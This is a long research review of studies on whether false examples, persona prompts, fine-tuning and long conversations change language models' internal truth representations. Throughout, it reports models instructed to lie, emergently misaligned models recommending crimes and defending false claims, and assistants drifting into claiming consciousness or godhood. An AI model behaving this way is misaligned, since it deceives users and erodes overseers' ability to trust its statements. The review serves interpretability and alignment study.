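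In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted one of several correct examples in the prompt. In their main task, the model must infer a hidden arithmetic operation, such as addition, from the examples. Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and two tasks, one corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted example's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

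Linear probes could detect both the correct and the corrupted operation in early-to-middle layers, while the logit lens showed little support for either until the late layers. Jiao and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, one in early-to-middle layers that responds strongly to the corrupted example and one in late layers that weakens support for the correct operation. Masking five to ten heads from either group improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, but never by more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. The models couldn't do these tasks without examples, so the correct answer also came from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows competition between two rules from the same prompt rather than a prompt overriding something the model learned in training.

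### A learned rule or a false belief

When Gemma-2 completes "3+3=" with 7, it gives the right answer to the task set by the examples. Few people would conclude that it now believes three and three make seven. Likewise, if the prompt consistently uses "sport" for vegetables, a model that answers "sport" for the beet may have correctly inferred how to use the word.

To test this objection, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on the film reviews, so that swapping the labels wouldn't make them false. Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the middle layers, which had beaten chance with the real words, no longer did. The researchers conclude that the model isn't just learning a relabeling and that the falsity of the labels matters.

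Unlike "A", "Positive" has a meaning before the model reads any examples. This fits a model that first finds the ordinary label and then swaps it, just as Gemma-2 seems to compute 6 before adding one. It rules out a model that treats the labels as arbitrary symbols from the start. Ye and colleagues describe both the label swap and the addition as an ordinary task followed by a second function that the model infers from the examples.

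Accuracy also fell in the late layers when the labels were random or half-correct. This drop is harder to explain as the model learning a rule, since those labels contain no consistent swap. Attention heads that copy labels from similar examples would produce it whether or not the labels followed a rule. So a model may sometimes infer a task and sometimes just copy, and it doesn't need to believe the false labels to do either.

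Models don't always learn the swap well, either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with inverted labels. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 90% accurate with no examples and 47% accurate with eight inverted ones. The other 53% of its answers followed the inversion, but a model that had fully learned the swap would have followed it nearly every time. On news topics, which have four labels, 21% of answers followed the inverted labels and 44% were still correct.

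Other results depend on the task and the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counted the flipped label as correct and found that all the models tested could learn it on text-understanding tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to flip the labels of financial news than to take on a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning performed badly on a flipped yes-or-no question about navigation, and fine-tuning did much better.

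### Whether truth stays readable

Halawi and colleagues consider the logit lens more informative than probes because it reads along directions that the model uses for its output. But even if "sport" overtakes "plant/vegetable" at layer 20, the model may still represent the beet as a vegetable along some other direction. We would need a truth probe on the same activations to find out.

Burns and colleagues ran a similar test on their unsupervised probe in 2022, putting a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's answers became 9.5 percentage points less accurate, while the probe stayed accurate. A probe trained with labels was 89.8% accurate without the wrong answers and 90.1% accurate with them.

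UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that produces the answer. The unsupervised probe's accuracy was stable in the encoder, but in the decoder it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the model's own accuracy. This is roughly what the answer-variable account predicts: truth remains readable in one part of the model, while the coming answer affects a probe closer to the output.

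The experiment is weak evidence about false examples, though. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from putting unrelated questions in front of the task. They did see UnifiedQA give more probability to irrelevant words such as numbers, which appeared in the wrong answers, and took this as some evidence of imitation. Their scoring also couldn't distinguish a completely reversed probe from an unchanged one. The unsupervised method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so they tried both and kept the higher accuracy.

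The unsupervised probe may also have found something other than knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency conditions, and reports experiments in which unsupervised probes picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. This objection doesn't apply to the probe trained with labels, so its result is more useful here.

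### Examples compared with instructions

False examples affect a model more gradually than an instruction to lie, because the model has to infer from them what it should do. Krishna Kumar found that one inverted example lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Campbell and colleagues' best explicit lying prompts made Llama-2-70b-chat answer wrongly almost every time, while GPT-J was still 37% accurate after forty permuted examples, though the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

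The examples often also conflict with an instruction. Krishna Kumar told the model to classify each review as positive or negative, then gave it examples with the labels reversed. A model that follows the examples half the time may be following the instruction the other half. Telling the model explicitly to reverse its answers, for example by saying that today is "opposite day", would remove this conflict.

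If the answers are this mixed, false examples should weaken an honest-trained truth probe in late layers more often than they fully reverse it. This is a prediction from the algebra, since Halawi and colleagues didn't train truth probes. Most of their tasks also ask the model to judge a text in the prompt, such as whether a review is favorable, rather than recall a fact like the location of Paris, so their results may not carry over exactly to truth directions learned from factual statements.

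The effects of false examples and lie instructions appear at similar depths. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after false ones diverge at layers 13 to 17. In the chat version, the honest and lying directions start to diverge at layers 13 to 15. These are different measures, accuracy and an angle between directions, so the overlap doesn't show that the same attention heads cause both effects. A test would be to find the heads that carry the effect of false examples in one model, remove them, and check whether the model can still lie when told to.

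## What a persona prompt changes in the truth readout

The system prompt "You are Charles Darwin" can lead a model to say false things, even though it contains no wrong answers and no instruction to lie. Playing Darwin in 1882, a model may assert that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Playing Aristotle, it may say that the Sun goes around the Earth. Both men would have been sincere, so to play them well the model has to work out what they believed rather than just reverse its answers. It could still represent those beliefs as false while playing the role, or it could represent them as true until the role ends.

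### Grouping speakers by truthfulness

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early theory that models learn about truth by learning about speakers. Writers who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others, and their texts share features such as a formal style. A model can group these writers together under what the paper calls a persona. It can then infer from a passage which group the writer belongs to and predict the next words accordingly. If this theory is right, a prompt that changes the speaker might change the truth signal directly.

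Joshi and colleagues' first evidence came from Alpaca. A linear probe given only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65% at the best layer. This is weak support for the theory, because a probe could score as well by detecting trick questions. The researchers themselves suggest that the signal may reflect a question's style or a false assumption in it.

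They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to most of TruthfulQA. This raised the share of truthful answers on the remaining questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The questions have few facts in common, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to answer truthfully or untruthfully. Part of the gain could come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, though untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

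In the arithmetic test, the researchers controlled all the training text. They invented operators with two meanings each and chose one at random as the true one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was right about different operators, so there was no group of truthful agents.

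Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer models on these equations and tested them on agent-operator combinations missing from the training data. When the training data contained groups of agents, a model extended an agent's record of truthfulness to the new operator. Without groups, it gave the wrong answer for the most truthful of the new agents, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator. This supports the idea that models can learn groups of speakers, but it can't show that the groups track truth, because "true" was only the researchers' label for one of two arbitrary meanings.

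Their last experiment is more directly relevant to Darwin. They trained two probes at the equals sign, just before the answer, one to predict the true result and the other to predict the false one. For four agents who ranged from untruthful to truthful, the first probe was 92% to 100% accurate and the second 79% to 96%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation stayed below 48%. The small model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker, as we would expect if the answer-variable account is right. But its training data contained many examples of both answers, which may have made it more likely than a large model to keep both.

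There is also evidence that ordinary language models represent kinds of speaker. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted Llama-3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and found that the main direction of variation separated the two groups, with the default assistant near the honest group. Because this direction separates characters rather than statements, we can't infer from it how a model playing Darwin represents the aether.

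### Darwin's errors and other errors

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, tests this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. The main experiments use 15 historical personas. Ten are real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Historical characters are useful because researchers know roughly what they believed, and the model can identify which of those beliefs were wrong.

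For each persona, the researchers generated 120 statements of each of several kinds. The table gives their own examples for Darwin.

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of statement in the top row. Both are false and cover similar topics, so if the persona changes their scores differently, the difference should come from what the character believed.

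The researchers induced each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, in the first person, came before the statement without naming the character.
- Light fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training used a short written "constitution" for the character. It taught the model to prefer answers that followed the constitution over its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself in character.

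With a system prompt, Llama answered questions about its identity in character every time. With 32 examples instead, it did so only half the time, and it often didn't adopt the obscure characters at all. If a persona has a weak effect on the truth readout, the reason can't be that Llama ignored the role when the persona came from a system prompt, but it might be when the persona came from examples.

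### Calibrated lift and the protection gap

The researchers trained logistic probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements and read each new statement at its last token. Raw scores from different probes aren't comparable, so they put them on a common scale:

z(x) = (s(x) − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s(x) is the raw score of a statement, s₀ is the average score of ordinary false statements, and s₁ is the average for true ones. A statement with z = 0 scores the same as the average false statement, and one with z = 1 scores the same as the average true one. The calibrated lift is z after the intervention minus z before it, so a lift of 1 equals the full distance between the two averages.

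The protection gap is a different measure. It takes the change in score for false statements that the persona would believe and subtracts the change for false statements that the persona would reject:

gap = Δ(believed) − Δ(rejected)

In the next table, the raw scores at layer 30 of Llama fell for every kind of statement, so a positive gap doesn't mean the persona's errors look truer than before.

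| Statements | System prompt | 32 examples | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, persona would believe | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, persona would reject | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| True, persona would accept | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Simple facts true in any period | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |

For the system prompt, the gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. The score for the aether claim fell, but the score for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth fell more. Much of the change resembles a constant shift. If we subtract that shift, the prompt moved the persona's errors 0.70 closer to the truths of the period, but if we don't, it moved them further into the false region. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that role-play has "no effect" on the readout needs to specify which one they mean.

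The size of the gap also depends on the units. At layer 56, the raw gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for light fine-tuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 examples. Sturgeon and colleagues also report a calibrated gap of about 0.04 for character training, using the original probe at the same layer. If both character-training figures describe the same readings, the distance from false to true is roughly 0.56 / 0.04 = 14 raw units. The system prompt's gap was positive for all 15 personas, but it would cover only about 6% of that distance. Results from Qwen fit this estimate. The calibrated gap under a system prompt there was 0.033, and it was positive for only 9 personas.

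Some of the gap may have little to do with the particular character. With 32 facts about the right person's life, Llama's gap at layer 30 was 0.88. It was 0.67 with facts from the other personas' lives, and 0.33 to 0.36 with neutral encyclopedia facts. The paper's main text describes these controls as failing to reproduce the effect, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama. The gap was also 0.88 with only 10 facts about the right person, although Llama stayed in character half as often as with 32.

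### Emergent misalignment

The paper compares role-play with a kind of training that doesn't name a character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as harmful behavior in unrelated domains after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

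This may itself be a case of taking on a persona. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after such training. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. Vetter and colleagues traced similar features in open models to web text about villains and domination.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice until 6% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. They then took probe readings on false statements from 13 categories, most unrelated to medicine. The calibrated lift was 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities and 0.27 for praise of the people who committed them, which gives the paper's headline figure of 0.28. The lift was 0.16 for conspiracy theories and only 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts.

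The probe for each fine-tuned model was retrained on that model, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. Retraining the probe didn't create the lift, since the lift for atrocity denial was even larger, at 0.48, with the original model's probe and scale. A Qwen model trained on insecure code showed a lift of 0.23 for the same category, although only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned.

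The exact size of the effect is less certain. The paper gives 0.28 in one comparison and 0.44 in another, apparently for the same model, layer and 7,049 training examples, and doesn't explain the difference. The categories also mix facts with values. The statement that Auschwitz was only a labor camp is plainly false, but labeling the claim that Stalin was a great leader "false" is partly a moral judgement. A higher truth readout on such claims could reflect a change in the model's moral evaluations. This matters less for atrocity denial, which mostly concerns questions of fact and showed the largest change.

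The readout for some false claims moved at least a quarter of the way towards true, which is the best evidence in the paper for the changed-belief account. But training caused this shift, and the changed-belief account of a prompt concerns a model whose weights stay the same.

The model also doesn't necessarily come to believe its training data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert single false facts about events, then used a truth probe to measure how far the true version still outscored the false one. The models that kept representing the true fact most strongly gave the most misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 across facts, excluding one exception. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model was less misaligned for 11 of 12 facts.

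The two studies took truth readings on different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the fact they had trained the model to assert, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used harmful claims outside the training data. A model could therefore represent its bad medical advice as false and still represent atrocity denial as truer than before. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of statement in one model.

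Emergent misalignment can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues reversed it with a few hundred harmless training examples, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as brittle, with little evidence of stable internal signs. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test whether the truth readout returns to normal just as fast. If it does, "a changed worldview" would be a poor description of what the first round of training did.

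### Comparing the three kinds of training

The paper places light fine-tuning, character training and emergent misalignment on a spectrum, with figures of 0.05, 0.124 and 0.28 for Llama, but each figure measures a different quantity. The 0.05 is the lift of the persona's false beliefs. The 0.124 is a calibrated protection gap at layer 30, though the paper calls it a lift. The 0.28 is the lift of statements about atrocities at layer 56.

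| Training | Reported change in readout | Cosine of old and new truth directions, layer 56 | Defended under challenge | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light persona fine-tuning | 0.05 (lift) | 0.82 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 (gap) | 0.40 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (lift) | 0.58 | 56% | 82% |

A fairer comparison supports the order of character training and light fine-tuning. With a retrained probe at layer 56, their calibrated gaps were 0.201 and −0.029 respectively, so light fine-tuning did not protect the persona's errors on this measure. The persona's false beliefs scored well above 0 on the calibrated scale even before training. After light fine-tuning they reached 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would accept.

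The evidence on character training is harder to interpret, because its gap shrinks from 0.201 to 0.04 with the original probe. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but recalculated the true and false averages on the trained model, the gap was 0.39, so the low figure seems to come more from the scale than from the direction. They also removed the direction that distinguishes the persona's errors from other falsehoods, and 61% of the gap remained. Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, a result that doesn't depend on the probe. Together, these results suggest that character training changed some of what the model represents as true.

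The paper compares a cosine of 0.58 for emergent misalignment, measured at layer 56, with 0.97 for light fine-tuning, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, light fine-tuning gives 0.82. Character training rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did, and emergent misalignment rotated it more in the smaller Qwen models than in Llama. The amount of rotation therefore doesn't measure how much a model's beliefs changed, since a model can encode truth along a new direction and still put the same statements on the false side.

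The amount of training could also explain some of the differences. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same recipe and number of examples (7,049) they had used for emergent misalignment. In Llama, the lift was 0.17 for Lovelace's false beliefs and 0.44 for the atrocity statements. So with enough examples, role-play training can move the readout by more than 0.05, though bad medical advice moved it much more. In Qwen, the Lovelace lift was slightly negative.

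### Backing down in character

The last two columns of the table come from behavioral tests that Sturgeon and colleagues adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). In the challenge test, the researchers put a false claim into the model's previous turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the model's answer defended the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true.

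When challenged about the aether, the lightly fine-tuned model playing Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdrew the claim while staying in character. This could mean that the model represents the aether as false, but it could also be a good impression of Darwin, since the system prompt described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty.

Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because lightly fine-tuned models defended the persona's true beliefs 65% of the time and its false ones 14% of the time. When the persona would have rejected a falsehood, they defended it only 0.5% of the time. Whether the models defend a claim therefore depends on both what the persona believed and what is true, since neither alone would predict all three rates. Models given only a system prompt or examples defended the persona's false beliefs even less often.

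The probe and the challenge test partly agree on individual statements. Lightly fine-tuned models defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

The 56% rate for emergent misalignment covers all 13 categories, including controls such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended these false claims at high rates too, even though the readout for these claims had barely changed. Before the training, the models defended false claims at most 3% of the time in any category. Within categories, a statement's probe score didn't predict whether the model would defend it.

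So a model can defend a claim that its truth readout still classifies as false. Sturgeon and colleagues call this a general rigidity about what the model has already said. The rigidity isn't complete, since Llama defended true statements less often than false ones (35% compared with 56%). But a high defense rate is poor evidence that the training changed a belief, so the evidence for the lift on atrocity claims has to come from the probe.

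### What "role-play is shallow" covers

The paper's conclusion that "role-play is shallow" applies to prompts, examples in context and light fine-tuning. With these methods, Llama and Qwen can speak as Darwin while a truth probe still places most of his errors nearer to the false side, and the models usually give up those errors when challenged. The conclusion doesn't apply to character training, although that is also role-play in the ordinary sense.

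The results also may not hold for answers the model generates under a persona. The probe reads a statement in the user's turn, so it measures how the model represents something another person has said to it. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statement in the assistant's turn, but they supplied the words in both cases.

This also makes role-play hard to compare with an instruction to lie. Campbell and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, found their reversals at the last token before an answer. A probe at the end of a user's statement might show no reversal even if the same model strongly represented "yes" a few tokens later, when asked whether the aether exists. So finding no reversal under a persona prompt is compatible with the answer-variable account but can't confirm it.

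Layer 30 is one of the layers where the plain-text probe fell to chance in chat format, so its scores there may not have measured truth. The scores by category, the comparisons with other people's biographies and the link between probe scores and defended claims all come from this layer. They do show that something about the persona affects the score. The results from layer 56, where the probe still worked, are more reliable.

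Even at a good layer, the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Many of the persona's errors were once respectable science, and textbooks still discuss them. Matching them with other falsehoods on the same topics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because "the aether transmits light" and "the Sun orbits the Earth" occur in different kinds of text. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating the two kinds of falsehood was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the truth probe just detects what the character would say, but a persona prompt could still change how plausible old theories seem.

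The deeper effects of training may not apply outside the role either. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The trained model acted as though it believed the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their character-trained models with the character's system prompt in place, so the model that defended its persona's errors 62% of the time might have rejected those errors in the role of an ordinary assistant.

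## How a role built up over a conversation reverses the readout

A role that develops from what the model has already said may change the truth readout much more than a persona prompt given before the conversation begins. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B after conversations in which the assistant claimed to be conscious or taught the spiritual power of chakras. On those topics, their probe came to score false answers above true ones, but it still read ordinary facts correctly.

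### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions on each topic and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Other questions were about the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

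They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and read the activations at that word. This shows how the model represents an answer that it might never have given itself. A logistic probe learned to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the generic questions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They summarised its scores as a margin:

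margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer.

An invented example uses two questions, "Can a hospital scanner detect chakras?" and "Are chakras invisible to hospital scanners?" Before the conversation, the factual "No" to the first scores 2 and the false "Yes" scores −1, a difference of 3. For the second, the factual "Yes" scores 1.5 and the false "No" scores −0.5, a difference of 2. The margin is the sum of these differences, 5. After the conversation, the factual answers score −1 and −0.5, and both false answers score 1. The differences are now −2 and −1.5, so the margin is −3.5.

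A constant shift or a general preference for "Yes" would leave the margin at 5, since a preference for "Yes" would favor the factual answer to one question and the false answer to the other. But the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals could make it negative while other questions stay correct.

### Opposite day

The first test was a short scripted exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the assistant agrees. The assistant then gives two example answers, saying that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The prompt combines an instruction to lie with false demonstrations.

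Gemma's accuracy on generic facts fell from 99.0% with an empty prompt to 11.8%. With the instruction alone, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers much less well. Adding the examples reversed their order. The order also reversed on a probe for ethical and unethical answers. The smaller Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the appropriate answer rather than the factual one, since training normally makes the two the same. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by the facts, and refitted it so that it had to rely on the component that stays the same in both versions. They used this probe for their main conversation results.

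### Consciousness and chakras

The consciousness conversation came from earlier published work with another model. A language model wrote the chakra conversation, in which the assistant ends up describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues changed the assistant's name to Gemma and replayed both scripts as though Gemma had produced them. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

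| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The percentages are rough because they are consistent with as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras, but a fall from 77.8% to zero is too large to be noise. The chakra questions are the better test, because whether a language model has experiences is disputed.

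The probe's margins changed with the answers, staying roughly the same for generic facts and becoming negative for the topic of each conversation. Refitting the probe to work under opposite day didn't help, since a probe trained only on empty prompts produced similar results. The conversations must therefore change the activations in some way that opposite day doesn't.

The stable readings for generic facts also rule out the simple explanation that Gemma merely classified the whole chakra conversation as untruthful text, as the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues would. If it had, its readings for facts about sound and space should have changed as well.

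The contrast between topics may be somewhat exaggerated, because Lampinen and colleagues favored layers where the probe did well on generic questions after these same conversations. The choice of layer can't account for the whole contrast, though, since results at other layers had the same ordering. The kind of probe matters more. The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, and kept the 70 of 100 runs that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions with an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic facts.

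The reversal was already present at about layers 24 to 26, where factuality first became reliably readable. But when a model is instructed to lie, probes trained on honest prompts still work in the earlier layers and reverse later. These conversations showed no such stage of correct readings before the reversal, which makes it harder to argue that Gemma first classified the chakra claims correctly and then converted the result into the role's answer. It could still have done so over a short range of layers, or at a token before the answer.

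### Scripts, arguments and stories

The readout reversed even when Gemma hadn't written the conversation. It changed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. So the reversal doesn't happen because someone else wrote Gemma's replies, at least for this topic.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readout swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a message saying that the assistant had been undergoing evaluation and should review its replies, followed by a reply criticising those earlier replies. This one exchange moved the margin for chakra questions substantially towards the correct answers, but the margin did not become positive. The margin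 for generic facts unexpectedly got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so the readout can weaken without a matching change in the answers.

Fiction had much less effect. In two further scripts, the assistant writes a science-fiction story at the user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the readout. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but far less than the consciousness conversation did. False content in the assistant's own turn is evidently not enough to cause a large change. In the conversations, by contrast, the assistant makes the claims in its own name.

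The reversal also varied with model size. It was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change on the topic questions, perhaps because it follows long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, so there was nothing to reverse and its results couldn't help show whether size matters.

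### Steering before and after the conversation

An activation read at the answer word comes too late to influence that answer, so to test causation, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before it. They fitted this direction to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions when the prompt was empty, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation. For the consciousness questions, adding the direction had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

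The chakra result counts against the simplest changed-belief account, in which the conversation changes only which claims Gemma represents as true. On that account, steering an activation towards "true" should still have favored "Yes". The reversed steering effect would make sense if Gemma, while in the role, answers "No" to claims it represents as true, or if the conversation has reversed how it encodes truth. The steering result can't show which of these explains the reversed readout, because the steering direction is not the one the probe reads. The consciousness questions also show that the readout can reverse without the steering effect reversing.

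### Changed answers in other models

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues found that conversation and reading can change the answers of much larger commercial models. They asked each model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked again. They called any change in the answer a belief shift and left the study of the models' internal representations to later work.

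After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 over ten rounds, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. After reading long texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing web research, so random variation between samples can't explain much of the reading effect.

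Geng and colleagues also gave the models tools whose use implied a position, such as booking a particular kind of restaurant. These choices shifted too, though not always by as much as the stated positions. During persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices shifted further as the conversation went on. The tool results offer some support for the idea that the models' beliefs changed, since a changed belief should affect more than the answer to one question. But the questions were mostly about values, where there is no factual answer for a truth probe to recover.

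Their masking test suggests that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. On a selected set of conservative texts and survey questions, Grok 4's rate of change was 90% both before and after the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Framing may also matter more in the chakra conversation, where the assistant's claims come with no real evidence.

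Other behavioral studies point to the same combination of topic and accumulated role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier findings that models drift away from their assistant persona in long conversations, especially when they reflect on themselves or talk with vulnerable users. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals with chatbots, and found that current models still responded in ways characteristic of those spirals. Drift can also be easy to undo. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions across 23 models and found that inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens moved all of them back towards their usual assistant style. This resembles the effect of the added evaluation message on Gemma, but none of these results shows what happened to the models' truth representations.

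### Why persona prompts have a smaller effect

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the readout still classified most of a historical character's errors as false under persona prompts. This result disagrees with Lampinen and colleagues, possibly because the methods differ in several ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case. It used short system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" on several models, including Gemma 3 27B, and scored complete sentences that the models had written.

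| | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | System prompt or biographical examples | System prompt | The assistant's earlier claims |
| Text scored | Statement in the user's turn | Sentence in the assistant's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn |
| Readout position | End of the statement | End-of-turn marker | The answer word |
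| Main result | Small, selective change | True answers still score higher | Answers on the topic reverse |

Von Klinski and colleagues put the true answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt. Their probe, trained partly on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, still separated the two in Gemma 3 27B with an average AUROC of 0.900. The lowest AUROC was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Several older probes reversed on the same text, so the choice of probe matters a lot. But Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed even though they had also trained it on prompts that called for wrong answers.

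A comparable probe on the same model did not reverse, even though the false claims were in the assistant's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues also found little difference when they moved their statements into the assistant's turn. Whose turn the statements appear in is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

Length alone doesn't explain the disagreement either. Sturgeon and colleagues' 32 biographical exchanges didn't produce a reversal in Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a 17-round game in which the assistant had answered 14 of the 16 earlier questions falsely to earn points, and their probe still separated true and false answers perfectly in Gemma 3 27B, though the test is made easier by the user's message, which gives the correct answer each time. The errors that the probe later scores aren't asserted in the biographical exchanges, and the wrong answers in the game are openly labeled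 as wrong. In the chakra conversation, the assistant repeatedly makes related claims and presents them as true.

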